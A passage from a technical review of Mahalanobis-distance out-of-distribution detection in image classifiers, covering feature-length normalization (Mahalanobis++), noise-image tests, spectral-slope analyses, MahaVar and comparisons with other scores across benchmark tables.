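where m_i is the projection of μ onto direction i. With many directions, the spread is small compared with the mean. Take 1,024 directions of variance 1 and a mean vector of length 32. The squared length then averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 78, so the length itself is about 45 and varies by only 2%.

Müller and Hein sampled feature vectors from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's training features and compared their lengths with those of the real features. The real lengths varied much more, both between and within classes, and had heavy tails. In the augreg ViT, lengths were distributed roughly as the Gaussian model predicts.

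The second check was a quantile plot, which compares sorted data with the values expected from a Gaussian sample, so Gaussian data fall on a straight line. Müller and Hein subtracted each training vector's class mean and plotted the results along three directions. SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another vision transformer, had far more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce, whereas the augreg ViT's values stayed close to the line.

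These plots pool all classes, so they can't separate the two assumptions. Unequal variances alone can produce heavy tails, even if every class is exactly Gaussian. For example, if half the classes have variance 0.5 and the other half 1.5, 0.72% of the pooled values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.27% for a single Gaussian.

The third check measures unequal variances directly. Let Σ_c be the covariance of class c alone, Σ the shared covariance and

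A_c = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ_c − Σ) Σ^(−1/2).

After a rescaling that turns Σ into the identity matrix, uᵀA_c u is the relative difference between the class's variance and the shared variance along a direction u of length one. Averaging its square over all directions gives

(2 tr(A_c²) + (tr A_c)²) / (d(d + 2)),

where d is the number of features and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Müller and Hein averaged this over all classes and got 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3 and 0.05 for the augreg ViT. The score is a mean of squares, so 0.26 means that class variances typically differ from the shared variance by about 51%, and 0.05 means about 22%. With some 1,280 images per class, sampling error would add only about 0.002 for Gaussian features, so it can't explain the difference between the models.

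Other studies have reached conflicting conclusions about which layers have Gaussian features. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) found that a separate Gaussian per class was appropriate only at the penultimate layer. *Igeood* (2022) tested each feature of a DenseNet separately within each class and found that features in earlier layers looked close to Gaussian, while those in the last block sometimes did not.

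Testing features one at a time can miss variation in length. Suppose the deviations from a class mean are Gaussian vectors of 1,024 independent features, and each vector is multiplied by its own random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. A single feature still looks almost Gaussian, with a kurtosis (a measure of tail weight) of 3.12 instead of 3. But the factor multiplies all 1,024 features at once, so the standard deviation of the squared Mahalanobis distance rises from 45 to about 210, and an OOD input would have to deviate much more to stand out.

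### Scaling a feature vector toward zero

To see how length affects the score, multiply a feature vector z by a number t and expand the squared distance to the mean of class c:

D_c²(tz) = t² zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2t μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

As t goes to zero, the first two terms vanish, leaving μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the origin to the class mean. If this distance is below the threshold for at least one class, the detector accepts every sufficiently short feature vector, whatever its direction.

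With 1,024 Gaussian features, ID inputs have an average squared distance of 1,024, and a threshold that accepts 95% of them is about 1,100. If the nearest class mean has a squared distance of 400 from the origin, an OOD vector with zᵀΣ⁻¹z = 1,600 and μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z = 100 scores 1,600 − 200 + 400 = 1,800, and the detector rejects it. Halving the vector's length lowers its score to 400 − 100 + 400 = 700, so the detector accepts it. Shrinking it to length zero lowers the score to 400, which is less than almost any training image scores.

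The origin can be this close to the class means even when the classes are far apart. If two class means are each at squared distance 400 from the origin (20 standard deviations), in perpendicular directions, the squared distance between them is 800 (28 standard deviations), which is enough to classify almost perfectly. But typical members of a class are farther from their own mean than the origin is, at 32 standard deviations, because small deviations in 1,024 directions add up.

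Müller and Hein tested the effect of feature length on SwinV2-B by scaling the feature vectors of NINCO images and leaving the ImageNet vectors unchanged. Doubling the length of the NINCO vectors lowered the FPR to zero. Halving it raised the FPR to about 100%, and the FPR stayed there down to length zero, where every NINCO image has the same all-zero vector.

Length also distorts comparisons between classes. If the vectors of one class are twice as long as those of another but spread over the same angles, their variance is four times as large. A detector with a shared covariance then rejects too many members of the long-vector class and accepts too many OOD inputs near the short-vector class.

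SwinV2-B showed signs of this bias. Longer vectors received higher scores among both ID and OOD images, so length was a confounder that changed the score without indicating whether an input was familiar. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet's validation images, the rejected images came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. With 50 validation images per class, rejecting the same number of images at random would affect about 923 classes.

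Feature length alone is not a reliable detector either. Across a range of pretrained models, Müller and Hein found that NINCO photographs often produced longer feature vectors than ID images, although earlier work had suggested that OOD images typically produce shorter ones. Artificial noise images tended to produce short vectors.

### The NINCO noise tests

Such images matter because a broken or covered camera can produce a black frame. Bitterwolf and colleagues released 17 kinds of synthetic image together with NINCO, including black, white, gray and monochrome images and several kinds of noise. Each kind has 400 images, with sizes and file formats copied from random ImageNet images, and serves as a separate test. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images.

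Bitterwolf and colleagues left these tests out of the average FPR and counted failures separately. Any good detector should reject such images, and an average can hide a complete failure on one kind. With a ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger version of ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and gray image but only 2.8% of the monochrome ones. With a ViT that had similar pretraining, it accepted none of these images.

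The plain Mahalanobis score, the relative distance and ViM each failed more than one test on at least 21 of the 26 models tested. Cosine similarity to the class means, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, failed more than one test on only seven models. It rejected every black, white and gray image on the ConvNeXt.

Müller and Hein trace these failures to feature length. Images with little variation often produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors, so a detector using the plain score can misclassify them as familiar.

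### Mahalanobis++ step by step

The normalized detector adds one operation to the 2018 procedure:

1. Run the training set through the network and record the penultimate features.
2. Divide each feature vector by its length, so that it becomes z/‖z‖.
3. Compute the class means and the shared covariance from these scaled vectors.
4. Divide a new input's feature vector by its length and compute its squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean.
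5. Keep the smallest distance and compare it with the threshold.

After normalization, z and tz receive the same score for any positive t, so a short vector can be classified as in-distribution only if its direction resembles those of the training features. The method has no settings to tune and needs no OOD data. Some earlier detectors also computed a Mahalanobis distance on normalized features, but their training procedures already normalized them. Müller and Hein applied normalization to the features of ordinary pretrained classifiers.

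In SwinV2-B, normalization lowered the deviation of class variances from 0.26 to 0.12 and brought the quantile plots closer to a straight line. The rejected validation images now came from 728 classes instead of 634. The augreg ViT's deviation stayed at 0.05.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR

Müller and Hein tested 44 public models with ImageNet as ID data. They used NINCO and SSB-hard as near-OOD data, and iNaturalist, textures and OpenImage-O (a set of varied photographs) as far-OOD data. The table gives the FPR at 95% TPR, averaged over all models.

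| Score | All five datasets | NINCO | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | 58.9% | 65.6% | 44.0% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 54.9% | 62.7% | 28.1% |
| Plain Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 53.8% | 62.5% | 29.1% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 42.9% | 52.9% | 23.0% |
| Relative distance | 41.8% | 49.2% | 58.8% | 30.5% |
| Relative distance, normalized | 38.9% | 43.2% | 53.3% | 29.3% |

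Normalization lowered the average FPR of the plain score by 7.6 points and improved 41 of the 44 models. Mahalanobis++ had the lowest FPR of all tested methods on 30 models. On NINCO, which contains no ID images, normalization lowered the FPR by 10.9 points, more than its average reduction on the other four datasets. In SSB-hard, by contrast, Bitterwolf and colleagues found an ImageNet object in 41.6% of the clear cases they sampled, so even a perfect detector would have an FPR well above zero on that dataset.

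After normalization, subtracting a background Gaussian no longer helped on average. The normalized scores with and without the subtraction were almost equal on near-OOD data, but the subtraction raised the far-OOD FPR by 6.3 points.

On SwinV2-B, normalization lowered the NINCO FPR from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same as the augreg ViT's FPR with the plain score. The table gives the FPR before and after normalization for this model and several others.

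| Model | All five datasets | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% → 26.7% | 69.8% → 46.7% | 22.7% → 13.3% |
| ViT-B16, CLIP pretraining | 43.2% → 28.1% | 65.0% → 44.7% | 28.7% → 17.1% |
| EVA02-L | 19.7% → 17.7% | 31.8% → 28.7% | 11.7% → 10.3% |
| ResNet50, supervised contrastive | 95.5% → 44.5% | 98.2% → 71.3% | 93.7% → 26.6% |
| ResNet50, ordinary training | 49.5% → 52.0% | 75.5% → 65.4% | 32.2% → 43.0% |
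| ViT-B16, augreg | 25.7% → 28.3% | 44.6% → 49.0% | 13.0% → 14.5% |
| ViT-L16, augreg | 21.0% → 23.9% | 36.4% → 41.9% | 10.7% → 11.8% |

The largest gain came from a ResNet50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. Before normalization, the detector did no better than chance on this model. Contrastive training normally compares vectors by direction alone, so it probably leaves their lengths poorly controlled. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, normalization also lowered the FPR for two contrastively trained ResNets, from 78.65% to 17.55% and from 81.77% to 18.59%. Without the contrastive ResNet50, the average gain on ImageNet would be 6.6 points instead of 7.6.

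With CIFAR-100 as ID data, normalization improved all eight networks and lowered the average FPR from 52.52% to 44.13%. Müller and Hein describe the differences as smaller than on ImageNet, but the average drop of 8.4 points is slightly larger. The gains ranged from 2.1 points on a ResNet34 to 14.1 on a SwinV2-S.

Normalization also improved results on the noise tests. The ViT-B16 with CLIP pretraining went from 14 failures in 17 tests to none, and SwinV2-B went from ten to none. Among the 39 models with published counts, the number that passed every test rose from four to 19. But a ConvNeXt-B trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet still failed 15 tests, down from 16, and a DeiT3-B16 went from 14 failures to 15. These failures can't be due to short feature vectors, because the normalized score ignores length.

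Later work supports normalizing feature length but reports smaller gains on some models. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, which also proposes partial normalization, normalization lowered the average FPR on 12 transformers only from 37.2% to 36.0%. *MahaVar* keeps the normalization and adds the variance of class distances to the score. This variance tends to be higher for ID inputs, which usually lie close to one class mean and far from the others.

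### Where normalization hurt

Normalization raised the average FPR on only three of the 44 models: the ordinary ResNet50 and the two larger ViTs with augreg training. The ViTs had little to gain, because their feature lengths varied little and did not correlate with the score. But their FPR rose by almost three points, which suggests that length still carried some useful information.

This exception depends on the details of training. A ViT-B16 called augreg2 starts from the same ImageNet-21K checkpoint as the augreg model but was fine-tuned with a different learning rate and different augmentations. It is slightly more accurate, at 85.1%, but its feature lengths vary strongly. Its average FPR was 54.2% with the plain score and 38.2% with Mahalanobis++, compared with 25.7% and 28.3% for the augreg model.

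The ordinary ResNet50 lost performance for a different reason. Normalization helped on near-OOD data but raised the far-OOD FPR by 10.8 points. ResNet101 showed the same pattern. Its FPR fell by 14.4 points on near-OOD data and rose by 5.7 on far-OOD data, although its overall average improved. With the relative distance, normalization raised the average FPR of all three ordinary ResNets by 8 to 13 points. In these networks, feature length evidently helped separate far-OOD images from ImageNet, and the plain detector had passed all 17 noise tests on each of them.

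### Does a better Gaussian fit explain the gain?

Müller and Hein attribute the improvement to features that match the Gaussian model better. But normalization both changes the fitted Gaussians and prevents OOD inputs from passing as in-distribution just because their feature vectors are short.

The scaling experiment on SwinV2-B changed only the length of the OOD vectors. The training features, and therefore the quality of the Gaussian fit, stayed the same, but the FPR moved from zero to 100%. Length alone can therefore determine whether detection succeeds or fails.

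The evidence that a better fit itself drives the gain is weaker. For 11 models, Müller and Hein report the deviation of class variances and the average FPR before and after normalization. The correlation between the drop in deviation and the drop in FPR is about 0.5, but falls to about 0.1 without the augreg ViT. One ViT's FPR fell by 16.7 points although its deviation fell only from 0.12 to 0.09. DeiT3-B's deviation fell from 0.24 to 0.15, but its FPR fell by only 7.3 points. Before normalization, the ConvNeXtV2-B with ImageNet-21K pretraining had a deviation of 0.23, almost as high as SwinV2-B's, but its FPR of 25.0% was as good as the augreg ViT's. The deviation score measures only departures from equal variances, so improvements in the tails may have contributed separately.

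Removing length alone is also not enough. On SwinV2-B, cosine similarity to the class means had a NINCO FPR of 45.9%, compared with 58.2% for the plain Mahalanobis score and 31.3% for Mahalanobis++. Only two of the 44 models did better with any of the cosine-based scores tested than with Mahalanobis++. The covariance matrix thus adds information about which changes of direction are unusual.

A density model that does not assume Gaussian features offers another test. If normalization helps only by making features more Gaussian, such a model should gain little from it. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, fitted flows to the penultimate features of frozen classifiers. A normalizing flow learns an invertible function f that maps the features to a standard Gaussian, and its name has nothing to do with scaling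 vectors to length one. The density at z is

log p(z) = log q(f(z)) + log |det J(z)|,

where q is the standard Gaussian density, J(z) is the matrix of derivatives of f, and the last term corrects for how much f stretches space around z. The table compares AUROCs with and without length normalization.

| Network | OOD data | Flow, raw features | Flow, normalized | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
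| CIFAR-10 ResNet18 | SVHN | 85.63% | 96.48% | 88.62% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 57.68% | 85.93% | 85.86% |
| ImageNet ResNet50 | Textures | 86.95% | 98.20% | 80.49% |
| ImageNet ResNet50 | iNaturalist | 49.78% | 81.75% | 88.39% |
| ImageNet ResNet50 | Places | 58.89% | 72.46% | 80.53% |
| ImageNet Swin-T | Textures | 87.87% | 92.94% | 81.72% |
| ImageNet Swin-T | Places | 79.56% | 77.02% | 80.33% |

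Normalization raised the AUROC by 11 to 32 points on both ResNets, even though a flow can in principle fit heavy tails and unequal variances. Cook and colleagues explain that a feature vector's length mostly reflects the classifier's confidence, while its direction reflects content, because the logits are ‖z‖ times the logits of the normalized vector, ignoring the constants. A perfect picture of a cat might have an unusually long feature vector, so a density model fitted to raw features could reject it. This supports length as a cause in its own right, but not conclusively, because Cook and colleagues trained each flow for only one pass through the data, and a flow may need longer to fit the raw features well.

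### Mixtures and flows as alternatives

An alternative to changing the features is to change the Gaussian model. Ahuja and colleagues used a mixture of several Gaussians for each class, which can fit feature distributions that a single Gaussian models very poorly. On ImageNet, Müller and Hein found that Gaussian mixtures did badly even on normalized features, with an average FPR of 56.3% over the 44 models, higher than that of softmax confidence.

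Too few samples may be one reason. If each class has its own covariance matrix, each matrix is estimated from only about 1,280 images, for as many as 1,024 features. By the formula for Gaussian data, the squared distance of a new input would be about five times too large on average with 1,024 features.

Flows have a different problem, which researchers first noticed on raw pixels. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe a flow trained on pictures of clothing that assigned a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. They found that flows learn correlations between neighboring pixels and general image transformations that aren't specific to the training images.

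Classifier features discard much of this pixel detail. *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) fits flows to features from several layers. Its flow has a linear part, which is equivalent to the Gaussian model of Lee and colleagues, and a nonlinear part that can correct for features that aren't Gaussian. *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) also keeps the Gaussians as a starting point. It multiplies their combined density q(z) by a learned factor,

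p(z) ∝ exp(−E(z)) q(z),

where E is a small neural network. The aim is to keep the Mahalanobis detector's strength on far-OOD inputs and improve on closer ones, where the extra flexibility should matter most.

Cook and colleagues' flows did best on far-OOD data. On the ImageNet ResNet50, the normalized flow beat softmax confidence by almost 18 points on textures but scored lower than it on iNaturalist and Places.

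Fitting the density more closely did not solve this. Training raised the likelihood of both ID and OOD features, and one flow's AUROC fell from 96.1% early in training to 84.4% by epoch 999. The decline began long before the usual signs of overfitting. The best stopping point depended on the OOD dataset and so can't be found without OOD examples, which is why Cook and colleagues trained every model for one epoch. The type of flow mattered less than differences in density-estimation quality would suggest. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, a residual flow, one of the best density estimators available to them, had an AUROC of 80.32%, compared with 86.33% for the older and simpler RealNVP. Training raises the density at ID features but does not directly control the density at OOD features, so a closer fit can make the two harder to tell apart.

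## Which pretrained feature spaces suit the distance

Length normalization lowers the FPR on most ImageNet models but raises it on a few, and the useful eigen-directions differ between networks. In *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) looked for properties of the ID features that predict how well the distance works on a given model. They tested 22 public vision transformers with ImageNet as ID data and the five OOD datasets that Müller and Hein used. Their 2026 revision, retitled *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, uses a different rule for adjusting feature length.

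### Pretraining and the final round of training

The table compares models that share an architecture but differ in their labeled training data. EVA02 is a vision transformer that first learns, without labels, to fill in hidden parts of images. ImageNet-12K is a subset of ImageNet-21K. The values are FPRs at 95% TPR, averaged over the five OOD datasets.

| Model | Labeled training data | Plain Mahalanobis | Relative distance |
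|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B16 | ImageNet-1K | 45.7% | 45.0% |
| ViT-B16 | ImageNet-21K | 53.2% | 39.8% |
| ViT-B16 | ImageNet-21K, then 1K | 35.7% | 37.6% |
| EVA02 | none | 53.4% | 44.0% |
| EVA02 | ImageNet-1K | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| EVA02 | ImageNet-21K | 56.5% | 36.7% |
| EVA02 | ImageNet-21K, then 1K | 40.8% | 40.3% |
| ViT-B16, CLIP pretraining | ImageNet-1K | 40.2% | 40.3% |
| ViT-B16, CLIP pretraining | ImageNet-12K, then 1K | 33.5% | 32.5% |

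The plain distance depends heavily on a final round of training on the ID classes, which lowered its FPR by 16 to 18 points in all three comparisons. The relative distance depends much less on this round, and with EVA02 it did best without it. Training first on a larger labeled dataset helped the two ViT-B16 models but not EVA02.

Classification accuracy is a poor guide to out-of-distribution detection. The ViT-B16 with an FPR of 35.7% classified 78.5% of ImageNet images correctly. BEiTv2, another transformer, reached 85.5% accuracy but had a higher FPR of 40.2%.

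### Removing directions from different models

Janiak and colleagues extended Kamoi and Kobayashi's direction-removal test to these transformers. They computed the FPR using only the K highest-variance directions, increasing K step by step, and then repeated the test starting with the lowest-variance directions.

Some models came close to their best FPR with few directions, while others needed almost all of them. The ViT-B16 trained only on ImageNet-21K had its lowest FPR when the score used just the lower-variance half of the directions. Its high-variance directions evidently add more noise than signal, whereas in Ren and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network the high-variance directions carried the signal.

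Smaller networks can also benefit from keeping only the main directions of variance in their features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier projected features onto these directions before computing the Mahalanobis distance. This improved the ranking in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks trained from scratch.

Janiak and colleagues also measured how much larger each direction's term is, on average, for OOD than for ID images. This separation did not reliably predict the FPR. One BEiTv2 model had larger separations than another but detected OOD images no better. The FPR depends on the spread of the scores as well as the gap between their averages. For example, if both groups have normally distributed scores, a gap of 100 with a standard deviation of 100 gives an FPR of 74%, while a gap of 60 with a standard deviation of 30 gives 36%.

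### Local dimension and spectral slope

Two properties of the ID features together predicted performance better than any single one. The first is the local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which data spread out around a typical point. If features evenly fill an m-dimensional surface, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbors inside it by 2^m. With r_j as the Euclidean distance from z to its j-th nearest neighbor, the estimate from k neighbors is

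LID(z) = −1 / (the average of ln(r_j/r_k) over j = 1 to k).

On such a surface, r_j/r_k is about (j/k)^(1/m). The average of ln(j/k) is about −1, so the formula gives approximately m. Averaging LID(z) over the ID images gives a single value m for the model.

The second property is the slope s of the within-class spectrum. Janiak and colleagues sorted the eigenvalues of the shared covariance from largest to smallest and fitted a straight line to their logarithms:

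ln λ_i ≈ a + s·i.

A slope of −0.01 means that each variance is about 1% smaller than the one before. Over 768 directions, the largest variance is then about 2,100 times the smallest. At a slope of −0.005, the ratio is only 46.

Across models, the product m|s| had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the performance of the plain distance and 0.72 with that of the relative distance. Detection tended to be better when the product was smaller.

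Janiak and colleagues first explained this as a trade-off. With few local dimensions, OOD inputs have few ways to stand out, so classes must be compact, which the researchers associate with a steep slope. With more dimensions, looser classes are enough. But this account doesn't explain why a small product should be good, since few dimensions and a shallow slope give the smallest product and should be the worst combination under the trade-off.

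The revision offers a more precise argument. Let δ be the deviation of a feature vector from its nearest class mean, and p_i the share of its squared length that lies along direction i. Then

D² = ‖δ‖² × W, with W = p₁/λ₁ + p₂/λ₂ + …

If all variances are equal, W is the same for every input. With variances of 4 and 0.04, W ranges from 0.25 to 25, depending on the direction of the deviation. A steep slope can therefore spread out the scores of ID images, which raises the threshold and lets more OOD images pass.

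However, the slope can widen the spread of ID scores only where features depart from a Gaussian model with a shared covariance. Under that model, the squared distance averages d with a standard deviation of √(2d), whatever the eigenvalues. Long deviations then lie mostly along wide directions, where W is small, so the two factors offset each other. Janiak and colleagues found that this happens partially in real features.

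The correlation may be inflated. Janiak and colleagues computed ten spectral measures for each of three matrices, plus two measures of dimension, on only about two dozen models. With so many possible products of these measures, some would correlate well by chance. The slope also depends on the number of features, because a model with 384 features must have twice the slope of one with 768 to cover the same range of variances.

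### Adjusting feature length by a power

Janiak and colleagues allow settings between the plain score and full normalization by replacing each feature vector with

z / ‖z‖^β

before computing the class means and the shared covariance. Setting β = 0 gives the plain score and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++.

The new length is ‖z‖^(1−β). If two vectors start with lengths 20 and 80, the ratio of the second's new length to the first's is 4 at β = 0, 2 at β = 0.5 and 1 at β = 1. At β = −1 the ratio grows to 16. Above β = 1 the order reverses, so at β = 2 the second vector is a quarter as long as the first.

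When Janiak and colleagues searched for the best β with OOD images, it varied widely between models and datasets and was sometimes negative. To choose it without OOD images, they use the product P(β) = m|s|, recomputed after scaling:

1. Compute P(β) on held-out ImageNet training images for a grid of values from −2 to 2.
2. Average P at the two ends of the grid to get a reference level.
3. Among the remaining values, choose the β whose P is farthest from this level.
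4. If P hardly departs from the reference level anywhere inside the grid, choose the β with the largest P.

Suppose P is 4, 6, 9, 8 and 5 at β = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The reference level is 4.5, and the rule gives β = 0, where P exceeds that level by 4.5.

The rule is a heuristic. For most models it selects the β with the largest product, although across models a smaller product correlated with better detection. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation across models need not identify the best β within one model. The reference level also depends on where the grid ends, so a different grid could change which β is selected. Their first version instead predicted β with a regression model.

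The table gives average FPRs for the main set of 12 models, for a larger set of 21, and for several single models.

| Model | Plain, β = 0 | Fully normalized, β = 1 | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| Average of 21 | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| ViT-B16, ImageNet-21K, then 1K | 35.7% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| ViT-L16, ImageNet-21K, then 1K | 25.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| ViT-S16, ImageNet-21K, then 1K | 51.0% | 41.6% | 42.6% |
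| ViT-B16, CLIP, ImageNet-12K, then 1K | 33.5% | 27.8% | 26.4% |
| BEiTv2, ImageNet-21K | 43.6% | 29.8% | 29.8% |
| EVA02-L, ImageNet-21K, then 1K | 37.0% | 37.8% | 40.2% |

Full normalization raised the FPR of the ViT-B16 by 3.0 points and that of the ViT-L16 by 2.9, and the rule avoided almost all of this increase. These two models account for over two-thirds of the rule's advantage over full normalization in the 12-model average. Across the 21 models, the chosen β did better than full normalization on 13, the same on two and worse on six. On EVA02-L, it did worse than both fixed settings.

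### Why normalization gained less here

Full normalization lowered the average FPR by only 1.2 points on these 12 models, compared with 7.6 points on Müller and Hein's 44. The choice of models explains part of the difference. The 44 included Swin models, ConvNeXts and ResNets, and a single contrastively trained ResNet50 contributed about one point of the average gain. Janiak and colleagues' 12 models are all vision transformers with a final round of training on ImageNet-1K. The gain was 2.8 points on their set of 21, which includes models without that round, such as the BEiTv2 in the table.

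The two studies also seem to have measured similar models differently. Müller and Hein reported a gain of 7.3 points for DeiT3-B, while Janiak and colleagues reported gains between 0.3 and 2.0 points for three DeiT3 models of that size. For what appears to be the same ViT-B16 with augreg training, Müller and Hein reported an accuracy of 84.5% and a plain FPR of 25.7%, while Janiak and colleagues reported 78.5% and 35.7%. A difference in image preparation could lower the accuracy and change the features. Both studies still found that normalization hurts this model by about three points.

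### Neural collapse and the spread of class distances

In neural collapse, the features of each class converge to their mean, and the class means become equally distant from one another. Three such means form an equilateral triangle, which needs two dimensions. In general, C equally spaced means need at least C − 1 dimensions.

The 2026 score *MahaVar* uses this pattern. If an ID input lies exactly at its class mean and all class means are a distance K apart, its squared distance is zero to its own class and K² to each of the other C − 1 classes. The variance of these distances across classes is

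(C − 1)K⁴/C².

An input equally far from every class has a variance of zero. The detector therefore starts from Mahalanobis++ and subtracts a multiple of the variance:

score = (the minimum over c of D_c²) − α × (the variance of D_c² over all classes).

Suppose two inputs each have a squared distance of 40 to the nearest of ten classes. The first has a squared distance of 100 to each of the other nine, and the second has 60. Mahalanobis++ gives them the same score because it uses only the nearest distance. Subtracting α times the variance of the ten squared distances separates them. The variances are 324 and 36, so with α = 0.05 the scores are 23.8 and 38.2, and the higher score marks the second input as less familiar.

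For centered feature vectors of length one, equally spaced class means and Euclidean distance, the variance is proportional to ρ, the share of the vector's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the class means. The remaining share, 1 − ρ, is the squared length of the residual outside that space, so the variance term adds information similar to the residual in ViM. In all 22 tested combinations of network and dataset with at least as many features as classes, ρ was higher on average for ID than for OOD images.

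Unlike this theory, the practical score uses Mahalanobis distances and doesn't center the features. Centering before normalization lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis++ on an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 87.05% to 78.70%.

Averaged over three ImageNet models and five OOD datasets, the plain score had an FPR of 62.86% and an AUROC of 80.24%. Mahalanobis++ had an FPR of 47.42% and an AUROC of 87.75%, and the version with the variance term had 44.74% and 88.64%. The variance alone reached an AUROC of only 59.91%.

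The AUROC gain over Mahalanobis++ was 1.2 points on both the ResNet-50 and Swin-B, but only 0.3 points on ViT-B. *MahaVar* attributes the smaller gain to ViT-B having 768 features, too few for 1,000 equally spaced class means. Three models are too few to test this explanation well.

The variance term can also worsen detection. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, it raised the FPR on SVHN from 60.15% to 83.94%, although it lowered the average FPR over six OOD datasets from 49.64% to 45.56%.

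Choosing α also required OOD validation images. A variant without α divides the variance by the nearest distance. On the ResNet-50, its FPR was 39.96%, slightly better than the tuned score's 41.27%, but it could become unstable when the nearest distance is close to zero.

Evidence on whether stronger collapse helps detection is limited. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite work by Harun and colleagues in which it did, but Ray's test of tighter classes on CIFAR-10 was inconclusive.

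### Mahalanobis scores against logit and neighbor scores

*MahaVar* also provides a recent comparison with other kinds of detectors. The energy score combines all logits, and GEN measures the entropy of the largest class probabilities. SCALE multiplies the penultimate activations by a factor that depends on the largest activations' share of the total, then computes the energy score. The neighbor score uses the distance to a nearby training example. The table gives average FPRs, with ImageNet as ID data in the first three columns.

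| Score | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ViT-B | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 68.1% | 65.7% | 65.4% | 51.3% | 79.9% |
| Energy | 64.3% | 76.1% | 70.3% | 39.8% | 78.3% |
| GEN | 65.1% | 55.3% | 59.6% | 41.4% | 78.7% |
| SCALE | 38.3% | 87.6% | 72.4% | 43.6% | 75.7% |
| Nearest neighbors | 61.4% | 60.4% | 67.4% | 45.7% | 78.7% |
| ViM | 57.7% | 55.8% | 50.5% | 57.5% | 77.9% |
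| Plain Mahalanobis | 83.9% | 56.3% | 48.4% | 66.5% | 90.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 45.1% | 48.3% | 48.9% | 49.6% | 70.3% |
| MahaVar | 41.3% | 44.5% | 48.5% | 45.6% | 68.0% |

On the ImageNet ResNet-50, SCALE had the lowest FPR, but it did worse than softmax confidence on both transformers. This is probably because ResNet-50's penultimate activations are never negative, while those of transformers can be, which changes what a share of their sum measures. Mahalanobis scores did best on both transformers. On ViT-B, neither normalization nor the variance term lowered the plain score's FPR, and ViM's FPR was only about two points higher.

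On CIFAR-10, the energy score had the lowest FPR and the neighbor score had the highest AUROC, at 91.81% compared with 91.12% for MahaVar. The neighbor score used only a random 1% of the training images, so a larger search set might improve its results.

The final round of training also affects the comparison with logit scores. In Janiak and colleagues' set of 21 transformers, Mahalanobis++ had a lower average FPR than the largest logit on all 17 models whose final round was on ImageNet-1K. The largest logit did better on the other four. The gap was widest on the EVA02 trained on ImageNet-21K, where the largest logit had an FPR of 34.3% and Mahalanobis++ had 50.6%.

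The neighbor score averaged 42.3% over the 21 models, ViM averaged 37.7%, and the Mahalanobis score with the chosen β averaged 37.2%. The gap between ViM and the Mahalanobis score was wider on NINCO, at 51.5% and 44.5% respectively.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 21 scores on 47 ImageNet classifiers, each tested with eight OOD datasets. Mahalanobis++ was the best score for 34% of the 376 classifier-dataset pairs, more often than any other score. NCI, which measures how well a feature vector aligns with the weights of its predicted class, was best for 17%, and the plain Mahalanobis score for 6%.

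Mahalanobis++ was the best score most often, but NNGuide, which combines the energy score with similarity to nearby training examples, came closer to the best score on average. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured regret, the gap between a score's error and that of the best score in the same case. They calculated error by averaging the share of wrongly accepted inputs over all possible thresholds. The average regret, in thousandths, was 16.0 for the plain Mahalanobis score, 7.2 for Mahalanobis++ and 4.6 for NNGuide.

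The average combines very different results across model families. Mahalanobis++ was the best single choice for ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT-B16 models, with average regrets of 0.9, 2.2 and 1.1. These figures imply an average regret of about 11.5 on the other 27 models. Sixteen of those were ResNet-50s with different training recipes, for which the best single choice was fDBD, a score based on distance to the classifier's decision boundaries.

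On smaller datasets, Mahalanobis++, which normalizes the features, beat the plain score in 93% of cases on VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and in 61% on fine-tuned vision transformers, but it was rarely among the best scores on either. On the VGG-13 networks, logit scores led for near-OOD data, and scores based on decision boundaries or neighbors did better as the OOD data became less similar to the ID data. On the fine-tuned transformers, residual and reconstruction scores were strongest. The distance did better on features from a frozen DINOv2 model with only a linear classifier added, where Mahalanobis++ was among the best scores on far-OOD data for three of four ID datasets.

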